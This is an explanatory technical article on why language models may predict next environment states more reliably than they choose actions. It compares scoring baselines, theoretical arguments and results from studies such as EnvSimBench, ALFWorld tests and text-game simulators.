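# Why language models simulate environment states more reliably than they choose actions in single-step decision tasks

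## The two roles and how each is scored

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of words and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Because text can describe almost any situation, researchers also build language models into systems that make decisions, where the model can play one of two roles. In the *simulator role*, it receives a description of a situation and an action, and predicts what happens next. In the *policy role*, it receives the situation and a goal, and chooses the action. In a customer-service system, for example, a model might predict what the order database will look like after a refund, or decide whether to issue the refund.

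Researchers often claim that language models are more reliable as simulators, which predict environment states, than as policies, which choose actions, even when the task is a single decision. The claim matters to anyone deciding which role to give a model in a system, but whether it holds depends to a worrying degree on how researchers score the two roles.

### The common frame

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, usually describes such problems as Markov decision processes (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). At each moment the environment is in some *state* s, and the agent takes an *action* a. A *transition function* T(s, a) gives the next state, or a probability for each possible next state if the outcome is random. A *reward* R(s, a) is a number that measures how good it was to take action a in state s. A *policy* π(a |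 s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

The language model replaces T, and sometimes R as well, in the simulator role, and π in the policy role. The same network can fill both roles. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that once states and actions are both strings of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), one network can learn to predict either from the other by ordinary next-token training. It also warns that plausible sequences do not guarantee accurate predictions of what an action does. In practice, the instruction at the top of the prompt sets the role. One prompt in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) begins "You are the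 transition function for the simulator", and another begins "You are the policy".

The agent often sees only part of the state, called the *observation*. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may print nothing on the screen. A simulator that predicts only the printed output could get every line right and still be wrong about which files are on the disk.

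### One grid, two prompts

*Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in both roles on a five-by-five grid. The agent's position is a pair of coordinates, from [0, 0] in the bottom-left corner to [4, 4] in the top-right, where the goal is. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall has no effect. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1.

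An agent is at [4, 2], on the right-hand edge. In a simulator prompt, the model receives the rules, the position and a move, such as "right", and has to give the next position. The answer is [4, 2], because the wall blocks the move. In a policy prompt, the model receives the same rules and position, is also told that the goal is at [4, 4], and has to give a move. The answer is "up".

What makes "up" the right answer takes slightly more explaining. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a cell d moves from the goal has a value of 0.9 to the power d − 1, if the agent plays well from there. For a move that does not itself reach the goal, the value is γ times the value of the cell it leads to:

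- Up leads to [4, 3], one move from the goal, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Right leaves the agent at [4, 2], two moves away, and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- Left and down lead to cells three moves away, and are worth about 0.73 each.

An *optimal action* is one with the highest such value. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses the same relation for language-model agents. An action is worth the expected value of the state that follows it, where value is the agent's chance of eventual success. On the grid, without the discount and with unlimited time, all four moves would tie, since the agent could always reach the goal later. "Optimal" here means "on a shortest path" because the tester chose to apply a discount.

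A *single-step decision task* scores a model on one choice from one state, so no later move can repair or compound an error. Some of these tasks end after that choice. In Murphy's example, an advertising system sees a web page and picks an advertisement, which the user either clicks or doesn't, and the choice has no influence on which page comes next. This kind of task is called a contextual bandit. In other cases, a tester takes one state from a longer task and asks for a single move. The grid question is of this second kind. The right move depends on later moves that nobody will play, so a model that does badly may be failing to look ahead.

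### What a lazy rule scores

The grid has 25 cells and four moves, so there are 100 state-action pairs. Each of the four walls blocks one move from five cells, so 20 pairs leave the state unchanged. A predictor that always repeats the current state, the *no-change baseline*, therefore scores 20%.

For the policy role, set aside the goal cell, where there is nothing left to do. That leaves 24 cells. In 16 of them, both "up" and "right" shorten the path. In the other 8, along the top row and the right-hand column, only one move does. A player who moves at random is right half the time in the 16 open cells and a quarter of the time in the 8 edge cells:

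(16 × 1/2 + 8 × 1/4) / 24 = 10/24, or about 42%.

So a model that scores 42% in both roles beats the baseline as a simulator but does no better than the baseline as a policy. One simple correction is to calculate (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline), which is the share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score that the model covers. By that measure, 80% accuracy becomes 75% for the simulator and 66% for the policy.

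Random play is easy to beat, though. The rule "always go right" is optimal in 20 of the 24 cells, without looking at the board. The equivalent shortcut for a simulator, guessing the next state without looking at the action, is right in only 29 of 100 cases. In a corner, two of the four moves leave the agent in place, so guessing that it stays there is right twice. In every other cell, the four moves lead to four different states, so the best guess is right once.

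| Rule | Role | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the current state | Simulator | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Best guess without seeing the action | Simulator | 29 of 100 | 29% |
| Apply the move, ignore the walls | Simulator | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Move at random | Policy | 10 of 24 on average | 42% |
| Always go right | Policy | 20 of 24 | 83% |

Measured against the stricter baselines, a model with 90% accuracy in both roles covers 86% of the distance from baseline to perfect accuracy as a simulator, but only 40% as a policy. The row about walls also shows that a predictor can reach 80% accuracy while failing every case where finding the next position takes more than plain addition or subtraction.

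On this grid, raw accuracy favors the policy role, but in other environments it can favor the simulator. ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks that many of these studies use, offers between 15 and 44 legal commands at each step in the version that Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. If only one command is correct, a random pick succeeds at most 7% of the time. In an environment where most commands do nothing, a simulator could score much higher than that by always predicting no change.

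### Scoring a prediction

*Next-state accuracy* is the share of predicted next states that match the true ones, so it depends on how a match is defined. The strictest rule is exact match. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave models the full stored state of a software environment, a call to one of its tools and the tool's code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and list the changes to the stored state. *EnvSimBench* then applied those changes to the old state and checked whether the result equalled the true new state. The state does not change in 100 of the 400 samples, so a model that never predicts any change would score 25%. The best of seven general-purpose models scored 42.3% overall and 23.0% on the samples where the state changed, which is the more informative figure.

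Exact-match scoring can also penalize minor differences. On failed tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the stored state right every time but matched the reply text in only 15% of cases, because it left off the structured wrapper around the message. Liu and colleagues score state and reply separately, which revealed the discrepancy.

Partial credit gives higher scores than exact match, even to an answer that just copies the starting state. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) had models work out a whole grid of about 250 cells after a series of operations. They report both exact match and *cell accuracy*, the share of correct cells in each answer, averaged over answers. After 64 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol got 13% of the grids exactly right and 81.6% of the cells. A copy of the starting grid never matches exactly but gets about 51% of the cells right. On the small grid, a successful move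 changes only one of the two coordinates, so giving half a mark per coordinate raises the no-change baseline from 20% to 60%.

*Grid-Bench* counts a missing or malformed answer as wrong when scoring exact match but excludes it from cell accuracy, so average cell accuracy can be misleading. Claude 5 Sonnet has the highest cell accuracy after 64 operations, 90.5%, but that average covers only the 58 valid grids it returned out of 192. GPT-5.6 Sol returned 191 valid grids.

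Some researchers don't use literal matching. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a second language model to compare the predicted observation with the true one. The prediction passes if it captures what the action does to the world, even if incidental details differ, and fails if it adds events that did not happen. This seems sensible for text environments, where the exact contents of an unopened drawer can't be predicted, but the judge's mistakes become errors in the score. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) counts a prediction as correct when it earns the full reward from the training procedure. This allows for paraphrase, but it evaluates the model on the same quantity that training increased.

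In an easier test, the model only has to recognise the next state. In *R-WoM* (2025), models see the true next observation beside a similar one from the same run and must pick the true one. Their accuracy exceeds 75%, but random guessing would score 50%.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) includes a variant in which the model lists only what changed instead of writing out the whole new state. This avoids much repetition, but an empty list is the same prediction as the no-change baseline, so the baseline still needs reporting.

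### Scoring a choice

The natural counterpart for the policy role is the *optimal-action rate*, the share of choices that are among the best available actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for grid navigation, computing the best moves with a standard search algorithm and accepting any of them when several tie.

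That requires an environment somebody can solve. Where nobody can, testers often give credit only for matching the action a human or expert program took. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that this score does not show whether a model is moving away from other valid actions or towards invalid ones. On the five-by-five grid, a perfect player who splits evenly between "up" and "right" wherever both are optimal matches a single demonstrated move in half of the 16 open cells and all 8 edge cells, for a score of 67%. A perfect simulator on the same grid scores 100%, because every question has exactly one right answer, so the policy role looks worse only because of how it is scored.

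Many studies instead report *episode success*, the share of complete runs in which the agent reaches the goal. This is what a user cares about, but it isn't a single-step measure because it depends on a whole series of choices, made in states that the agent's earlier choices produced. If the "always go right" player starts in the bottom-left corner, it makes four optimal moves, reaches [4, 0] and pushes against the wall until time runs out. Its optimal-action rate over the 24 cells is 83%, but its episode success is zero. Another player might bump into the left wall 42 times and then walk straight to the goal in eight moves. With a limit of 50 moves, that run is a success, though only 16% of its moves were optimal.

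Counting the correct moves along a run does not fix this. With the same limit, the "always go right" player makes 4 optimal moves out of 50, so it scores 8% over the states it visits, compared with 83% over all the cells. Deußer and colleagues saw a similar drop when they tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from listed options and writes no text, on BabyAI-Text navigation tasks. Jev agreed with an expert program on 52% of first moves, which is the relevant figure for a single-step claim. From the seventh move on it agreed 7% of the time, largely because it kept walking into the same obstacle, and its average over all steps was 8.6%.

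An agent can also choose optimal actions more often without succeeding more often. Jev chose the optimal action in 90.0% of its blackjack decisions, compared with 68.6% for a simple rule that never risks going over 21, yet both won 42.6% of hands because the outcome depends mostly on the cards. In one of the mazes that Arghal and colleagues built, placing a useless key on one of two equally short routes raised the agent's share of optimal moves from 74.3% to 76.0% but lowered its success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%.

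### The claim in testable form

A fair test therefore puts one model in both roles on the same states, gives each state equal weight, accepts every optimal action and measures each role from its own baseline. The claim then reads: *on the same states of the same environment, a language model covers more of the distance from the best trivial baseline to a perfect score when it predicts the next state than when it chooses an action.*

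The claim that models simulate more reliably than they choose can be false in two ways. Simulation may be no better than choice once each is compared with a baseline, for example when most of a model's accuracy in predicting the next state comes from actions that change nothing. Or the model may choose just as well as it simulates. If it finds an optimal move in all 24 cells of the grid, it can't score higher as a simulator, and any gap in episode success would need another explanation.

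## Theoretical reasons why prediction could be easier than choice

There are three main reasons to expect a language model to predict better than it chooses. The rules of an environment may be shorter to write down than a good policy for it. A careful choice requires several predictions. Training text may also contain better information about what follows an action than about which action is best. Each reason holds in only some environments.

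### Description length

Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, proposed picking a language model's role by asking which takes fewer bits to describe, the world model or the policy. They rely on a standard theorem of machine learning. If a rule h takes |h| bits to describe and a learner fits it to m independent examples, then with probability above 1 − δ:

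error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.07 for a 100-bit rule and 0.22 for a 1,000-bit rule. If both rules fit the examples equally well, the shorter one has the better guarantee.

The simplest example Zhao and colleagues give is multiplication. One way to multiply two n-digit numbers is to look up the answer in a table with a row and a column for every number. That table has 10,000 entries for two-digit numbers and 100 million for four-digit numbers. Long multiplication needs only the 100 products of single digits and a short procedure that is the same for numbers of any length. Zhao and colleagues compare the full table to a policy, because it goes straight from question to answer, and the single-digit products plus the procedure to a world model with a planner. They cite tests in which GPT-4,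 answering directly, got 100% of single-digit products right, 99% of two-digit products and 4% of four-digit products. A program that ran long multiplication using GPT-4's single-digit answers would always be right.

In a small flight map from slides by Lee, Hsu and Zhao (2023), a traveler going from Singapore to New Orleans should fly to San Francisco first. A policy has to store the next stop for every pair of current city and destination. A world model has to store only which cities are connected by direct flights, because a standard search program can then find the route. If 130 cities each have direct flights to five others, the flight list has 650 entries and the policy table has 16,770. With ten times as many cities, the list is ten times as long and the table is about a hundred times as long.

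Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 68 large cities and 62 mid-sized ones. In one condition the model wrote the whole route. In the other it listed the cities with direct flights from a given city, and a search program assembled the route. The second method did better throughout, and its lead was larger for mid-sized cities. Zhao and colleagues had expected the larger lead because the world has more mid-sized cities. Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5's training data contained less about flights between smaller cities. A route counted as correct if every flight in it existed, so the test measured recall of real flights more than the ability to find the best route.

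The argument has bigger problems. The theorem only puts an upper limit on error, so a long rule can still do well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they also have to assume independent examples, a small training error in both roles, and a language model that learns roughly as if it were choosing among tables or flight lists. More importantly, a policy can be described more briefly than by a table. "Search this flight list for the shortest route" is a policy, and describing it takes only the flight list and a fixed search program. The shortest description of a good policy is therefore never much longer than the world model it could be computed from. The comparison with a table is fair only if the policy has to answer without working anything out.

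A policy can also be shorter than a model of the environment. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a tourist itinerary, which is easier to write down than a list of every sight in the city and how long to spend at each.

Their main experiment, on household tasks such as putting an apple in the fridge, is often cited as evidence that language models can serve as world models. It used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries many sequences of actions in simulation and concentrates on the promising ones. GPT-3.5 guessed where objects were likely to be and suggested which actions to try first. The table gives success rates in apartments like those in the example data.

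| Method | One familiar task | New pair of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 chooses every action | 83.4% | 48.2% |
| Search with GPT-3.5's locations and suggestions | 91.4% | 72.6% |
| The same search without its suggestions | 0% | 0% |
| The same search without its locations | 3.2% | 0% |
| The same search with everything visible | 94.0% | 78.5% |

Combining GPT-3.5 with search helped most on the hardest tasks. On new combinations of three tasks, this method succeeded 33.6% of the time, against 5.4% for GPT-3.5 alone. But GPT-3.5 never predicted the effect of an action, because Zhao and colleagues supplied the transition function. The experiment therefore tested the model's knowledge of where things are kept. Although the world model was also the shorter description by their count, the search never succeeded without GPT-3.5's suggestions, because there were too many action sequences to try.

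### Short rules and long calculations

The household result suggests that the amount of calculation matters more than the length of the description. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) proved that one can be large while the other is small. In one of their environments, the state contains a logical formula, such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)". The agent can give up at once for a reward of 0.5. Otherwise, it sets the variables to true or false one at a time and earns 1 if the formula is true, or nothing if it is false.

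Predicting the next state is easy because each action changes one variable and advances a counter. A circuit of fixed depth can compute both the transitions and the rewards. Choosing the optimal first action is NP-complete, since it requires knowing whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true. With 50 variables there are about a million billion settings, and no known method is fast for every formula. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already proved a gap between the world model and the value function, but Feng and Zhong point out that a shallow neural network could close that gap.

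This is the best theoretical case for the claim, but it covers a single choice taken from a longer task and doesn't carry over to every task that ends after one choice. As Feng and Zhong note, the value of an action at the last step is just its reward. If the reward is easy to compute and there are only two actions, an agent can compute both rewards and choose the action with the larger one. But if the agent has to set all 50 variables in a single action, finding a good answer is as hard as before, even though checking any one answer is still easy. The difficulty comes from the number of alternatives the agent has to search, which can be enormous even in one step.

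If search is the obstacle, a program that is good at search can do it instead. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the conditions and effects of 41 actions in a formal planning language. For putting down a block, for example, the condition is that the robot is holding it, and one effect is that the block is on the table. A conventional planner then used these descriptions to search for a plan.

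| Who plans | Household tasks | Logistics tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with feedback from a plan checker | 48% | 33% |
| Conventional planner | 95% | 100% |

The middle row shows most clearly that knowing the rules was not enough. GPT-4 received a full description of what every action required and did, and up to eight rounds of feedback on its mistakes, but it still failed most of the tasks, often by producing the same plan again.

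The 95% and 100% are weaker evidence of GPT-4's ability as a simulator. Its first version of the rules contained 59 errors among about 430 parameters and conditions. For instance, it overlooked that something might be stacked on top of the object the robot was picking up. People found the factual errors and explained them to GPT-4, which corrected them before the planner ran. The tasks also required whole plans, not single choices. GPT-4 had one advantage as a planner, because part of what makes an action good is a human preference that nobody wrote into the rules. The conventional planner sometimes did odd things that the rules allowed, such as resting a knife on a toaster, which GPT-4 rarely did.

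### A choice built from predictions

The second argument is that a deliberate choice requires several correct predictions. An agent has to predict the outcome of each action, put a value on each outcome and compare them. If it has four actions and predicts each outcome correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets all four right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. ALFWorld offers 15 to 44 commands at each step, which lowers the figure to 21% for 15 commands and 1% for 44, before counting any mistakes in valuing the outcomes.

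But an agent can choose the best move even when some of its predictions are wrong. For an agent at [4, 2] on the five-by-five grid, the best move is "up". Suppose its predictor is always right about the blocked move, "right", and 90% accurate about each of the other three. When it errs, it predicts that the agent stays where it is. All four predictions are correct only 73% of the time, but "up" looks best whenever the prediction for "up" is correct, even if others are wrong. If the agent breaks ties at random, it chooses "up" about 95% of the time, so its choices are more reliable than its predictions.

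Errors in the other direction are much worse. Suppose an agent has 44 commands, only one of which is right, and that one doesn't finish the task immediately. If the predictor wrongly forecasts immediate success for each of the other 43 just 1% of the time, at least one false success appears in 35% of states, and the agent picks it. Choosing the highest predicted value favors overestimates, so whether composition hurts depends on which errors the predictor makes.

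*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* includes a direct test on ALFWorld. At every step, a small language model proposed four actions. A predictor forecast the observation after each action, and a *critic*, trained to estimate the chance of eventual success, scored each forecast. The agent then took the action with the highest score. All three parts were versions of the same small model.

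| How the agent picks among its proposals | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Takes one proposal | 54.4% |
| Takes the most frequent of four | 56.9% |
| Predicts with the untrained base model, then values | 61.7% |
| Predicts with a trained model, then values | 66.4% |
| Observes the true outcomes, then values | 70.4% |

Breaking the choice into parts helped, even when the predictor had not been trained for its role. This is consistent with the idea that the model doesn't use all of its predictive ability when it chooses directly, although the critic was trained on rewards and added knowledge of its own. The results are also success rates for whole episodes, not scores for single steps.

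The weak part appears to be valuing outcomes. Even when given the true outcomes, the agent failed nearly 30% of the time. In 195 pairs of actions from the same state, the critic gave the higher value to the better action in only 57%. It was more accurate when its two values were far apart, with 71% correct in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps. It also correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none.

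An agent can sometimes choose well without valuation, so choice doesn't always require the three-part procedure that the argument assumes. Feng and Zhong describe a second environment, in which the state is a logic circuit and each action computes the output of one gate. The agent earns a reward if the final output is 1. A good policy is to compute any gate whose inputs are already known, which is easy. Finding the value of the starting state takes far more calculation because it depends on the output of the whole circuit.

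### What an error costs

Choosing actions by the critic's values raised success by 13.5 percentage points when the agent could see the true outcomes, even though the critic's 57% accuracy was close to chance. One likely reason is that many of the critic's mistakes were between actions of nearly equal value. A short proof gives an upper bound on the value lost through such mistakes.

Let Q(a) be the true value of action a, and let Q̂(a) be an estimate that is off by at most e. The best action is a*, and a *greedy* chooser takes the action b with the highest estimate, so Q̂(b) is at least Q̂(a*). Then:

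Q(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − e ≥ Q̂(a*) − e ≥ Q(a*) − 2e

If every estimate is within e of the true value, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best one, however many actions there are. At [4, 2] on the grid, "up" is worth 0.9 and the next-best move, "right", is worth 0.81. If every estimate is within 0.04 of the truth, "up" must have the highest estimate. If the estimates can be off by 0.05, "up" might be estimated at 0.85 and "right" at 0.86. Choosing "right" would then lose 0.09, just under the 2e limit of 0.10.

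Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved the general version for an agent that keeps choosing this way. Its loss can reach 2e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 20e when γ is 0.9. For a single choice, only the immediate reward counts, so γ is 0 and the limit is 2e again, its lowest value. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same limit and adds that where value falls steeply away from the best action, the chosen action must also be close to the best one.

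*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains that errors do the most harm when they are about as large as the difference in value between two actions. If the difference is much larger than the error, the chooser still picks the better action. If it is much smaller, the worse action is almost as good.

All of this protects the value an agent obtains, but not its optimal-action rate. If one action is worth 0.501 and the other 0.500, an error of 0.001 is enough to make the agent choose the worse action every time. Its optimal-action rate is then zero, even though it loses almost no value. A study that reports only the share of optimal actions can therefore make performance in the policy role look much worse than it is.

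Errors that affect all the estimates equally do not change which action looks best. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between accuracy and good decisions with two actions whose true values are 80 and 100. Estimates of 180 and 200 would be far off but still favor the better action, while estimates of 92 and 90 would be much closer but favor the worse one. They also argue that some states matter far more than others. If an agent has to walk along a cliff, mistakes about the cells near its path could be fatal, while mistakes about distant cells hardly matter. Their experiments in 31 text environments fit this view, since success depended mostly on a few key steps.

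Two studies from 2026 found that more accurate models were not always more useful for making decisions. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), language models advised an agent in a strategy game with several players. Opus and Sol improved the agent's decisions more than Kimi did, although they scored lower on a forecasting test. They were better at judging what opponents intended and which way an action would push events. In *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026), picking a good plan took less evidence than predicting in detail what each plan would do. A world model ranked 64 possible three-step plans after seeing different amounts of evidence about how its world behaved. The plan it picked improved mostly over the first 16 observed executions, while its ranking of the full set kept improving after that.

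### Policies simpler than their worlds

In some environments, choosing is easier than predicting. On the five-by-five grid, "go up until you reach the top, then go right" is optimal in all 24 cells. If the room also has 20 lamps that each turn on or off at random after every move, the same policy is still optimal, but a simulator that has to state exactly which lamps will be on can be right only about once in a million attempts.

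That comparison is a little unfair, because a simulator could report a 50% chance for each lamp, which is short and correct. It couldn't do that if the lamps followed a complicated rule it didn't know. The random lamps have real counterparts. In the ALFWorld test described above, the trained predictor predicted 99.7% of new observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when they revealed new objects.

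*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that the facts that determine a good action can be sparse in the next observation or spread over many earlier ones. A model could therefore predict the next observation well but learn little about what to do. For example, heating a mug may produce only a brief confirmation, even though it fulfils a condition of the task, while opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects.

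Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked how much of a simulator a good policy must contain. They imagined an observer who sees which action an agent takes for each of many goals and tries to work out the environment's transition probabilities. They proved that if the agent must reach each goal with its next move, the observer can learn nothing useful about any of these probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. With two actions, for example, the agent's choice reveals only which one is at least as likely to succeed. The agent would choose the same action whether the chances of success were 90% and 20% or 2% and 1%.

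The result reverses for longer goals. Suppose an agent succeeds at least 95% as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to n stages. If a transition's true probability is 0.5, the observer can recover it to within about 0.73 when n is 2, which is useless, and to within about 0.07 when n is 100. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state.

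An agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must contain the information a simulator needs, so in that sense choosing well is at least as demanding as simulating. But in a task that ends after one move, an agent can choose perfectly while knowing much less than a simulator would. This is a serious objection to the claim that prediction is easier than choice in such tasks. However, the objection concerns what an ideal agent needs, and a language model might still have learned more about outcomes than about choices.

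### What text records

The third argument is that the difference could come from the training examples, since the same next-token training can teach a model both to predict states and to choose actions. In the record of a chess game, the position after each move follows from the rules, however good the player was, but the move itself only shows what that player did. A model that perfectly imitated many such records would simulate the board perfectly but play like a typical player.

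Chess records show what followed each move but rarely establish which move would have been best. Ordinary text may resemble them, though this is a conjecture. It seems plausible for bug reports, laboratory notes and news stories, which usually mention what happened after somebody did something and rarely establish what the best action would have been. Guan and colleagues make a related claim, that training on web-scale text makes language models better at capturing the causal dependencies between actions than at putting actions in order, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Recipes, manuals and advice columns are exceptions, since their purpose is to recommend good actions. Also, a record usually contains the outcome of only the action somebody took, while a deliberate choice requires predictions for the alternatives as well.

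Text is also an unreliable record of outcomes. People tend to leave out what everybody knows and write about what is unusual, which is called *reporting bias*. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) uses this bias to explain why language models separate possible events from impossible ones more easily than likely events from unlikely ones. Impossible events rarely appear in text, while unlikely ones are often written about. A simulator has to predict ordinary outcomes, which people may not have written down.

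It is less clear whether larger models overcome this. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) asked models for the typical colors of objects and concluded that very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. For models trained on images and captions, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that more data and larger models did not by themselves fix the reasoning gaps that reporting bias causes, though it says the trend could change at much larger scales.

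The other half of the argument is that imitating typical choices doesn't necessarily produce the best ones. *From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a language model that learned from the records of many experts. Under the paper's assumptions, the model infers from its prompt which situation it is probably in, then acts like an expert drawn at random from those who fit. An agent that only follows the model's suggestions can keep doing worse than the best policy, by the same average amount, for as long as it runs. The agent does better if it occasionally tries something else, because the model has to learn how an unfamiliar environment works and its suggestions don't produce enough exploration. The proof therefore applies to repeated attempts and doesn't imply that an imitator's first choice will be poor.

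Imitators can even beat the people they learned from. *Transcendence* (2024) trained chess models only on games by players below a certain rating. When the models almost always picked their most probable move, instead of sampling in proportion to probability, some of them played better than any of those players. Picking the most probable move works like taking a vote among the players. If players find the best move 40% of the time and scatter their mistakes over many other moves, the best move is still the most common, so the model plays it. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, the model makes it too. The vote over four proposals on ALFWorld added only 2.5 percentage points, which suggests that most of that model's mistakes were shared across proposals.

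The training-data argument also applies mainly to models trained only on text. Developers now train many language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that work, even if people wouldn't typically take them. This should improve how models choose actions more directly than how they predict states, so any advantage that text gives to prediction could shrink or disappear.

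## Tests of how accurately language models predict the next state

Researchers have also tested simulation separately, one prediction at a time, so that an error in one prediction doesn't affect the next. Accuracy ranges from 0% to 100%, depending mostly on how many things the action changes and whether the prompt includes everything the change depends on.

### GPT-4 on 31 text games

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, traces exact-match scoring of single steps to *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* That study used 31 text games about simple scientific and common-sense ideas, such as mixing paint or the temperature of bath water. Each game stores its state as a list of objects, about ten on average, with properties such as temperature, size and container. The researchers followed a winning sequence of moves through each game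 and recorded what every valid action would do at each step, which gave 76,369 transitions. They tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them.

The tests also separated changes caused directly by an action from changes the environment makes by itself. For example, when a player turns on a sink, the direct effect is that the sink goes from off to on. Water then fills a cup standing in the sink without any further action. GPT-4 predicted each kind of change separately and then both together, writing out either the whole next state or only the differences. The table shows its accuracy when the prompt included game rules written by a person. "Changed" means that the correct answer differs from the state GPT-4 started with.

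| What GPT-4 predicted | Whole state, changed | Whole state, unchanged | Differences, changed | Differences, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 77.5% | 68.4% | 90.2% |
| What the environment does by itself | 38.6% | 73.8% | 22.2% | 92.3% |
| Both together | 59.9% | 63.5% | 51.6% | 73.9% |

In every condition, GPT-4 correctly predicted no more than 59.9% of the complete transitions in which something changed. It was much worse at predicting changes that happen in the environment by themselves than at predicting the direct effects of actions. When it had to predict both together, it often failed to update properties that it updated correctly when predicting only the environment's own changes.

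Having GPT-4 write only the differences between states improved its accuracy when nothing changed, because the right answer was then an empty list, but reduced it when something did change. When GPT-4 wrote out the full state instead, it failed on more than a third of the complete transitions where it only had to copy its input. Removing the rules from the prompt lowered accuracy from 59.9% to 54.1% and from 38.6% to 24.4%.

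Four of the researchers also did the task themselves on five games and got 80% right, compared with 49% for GPT-4. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because they had picked the games on which GPT-4 was worst at predicting the effects of actions. Still, the human score suggests that the prompts contained enough information for a much higher score than GPT-4's.

### How much of the accuracy is copying

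A single accuracy figure for these games hides how often nothing happens. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, give GPT-4's accuracy as 73.90% on unchanged states, 51.60% on changed ones and 64.76% overall. These figures fit together only if about 59% of the test transitions change nothing:

0.59 × 73.90% + 0.41 × 51.60% = 64.76%

A program that always copied the current state would score about 59%, six points below GPT-4. GPT-4 closed 14% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. It predicted about half of the real changes but introduced errors into a quarter of the states that should have stayed the same.

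Wu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on the same task, first on example answers from a stronger model and then with rewards for correct predictions. The reward stage raised its overall accuracy from 32.87% to 63.24%, almost level with GPT-4. Almost nine tenths of that gain came from better predictions for states that did not change, where accuracy rose from 38.88% to 83.66%. Accuracy on states that did change rose only from 24.21% to 33.80%. A version trained with a simpler reward reached 57.01%, slightly less than it would have scored by always copying the current state.

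The gap between predicting unchanged and changed states is even wider in *EnvSimBench*, where Liu and colleagues tested seven models on calls to software tools. Every model predicted the stored state correctly in 99% or 100% of the cases where it did not change, but in only 10% to 23% of the cases where it did. The near-perfect scores may partly reflect a bias towards predicting no change, since many models listed no changes at all when five or more entries should have changed.

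These results considerably weaken the claim, because the models are least accurate on actions that change the state, and decisions usually depend on those actions.

An average can mislead even when changed states are reported separately, because some changes are both common and easy to predict. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on a text game in which a player moves between objects, picks them up and combines them. Water makes a seed grow, a grown plant makes a baby herbivore grow, and a large herbivore needs two plants. A prediction counted as correct if the true next state was among the three valid states that the model rated most likely.

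| Transition | Test cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to an object | 120 | 82% |
| Picking up one object | 20 | 100% |
| Holding two objects | 7 | 0% |
| Growing a plant | 12 | 0% |
| Growing a small herbivore | 6 | 0% |
| Growing a large herbivore | 3 | 0% |

The model predicted the next state correctly in 70% of the 168 cases, but it failed every case in four of the six categories. Only the breakdown by category reveals this problem. A no-change baseline would not have revealed it, because moving changes the state.

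The model may have scored zero because the prompt in this condition contained no hypotheses about how the game worked, not because it couldn't apply the rules. Levy and colleagues also had Phi-3-mini write such hypotheses from observed transitions and added them to the prompt. With the most representative observations, accuracy on growing plants rose to 94%. But some of the hypotheses contained examples of the transitions themselves, and when the researchers reworded the game's descriptions, accuracy on growing anything was zero again. The model had probably learned some of the answers without learning the rules behind them.

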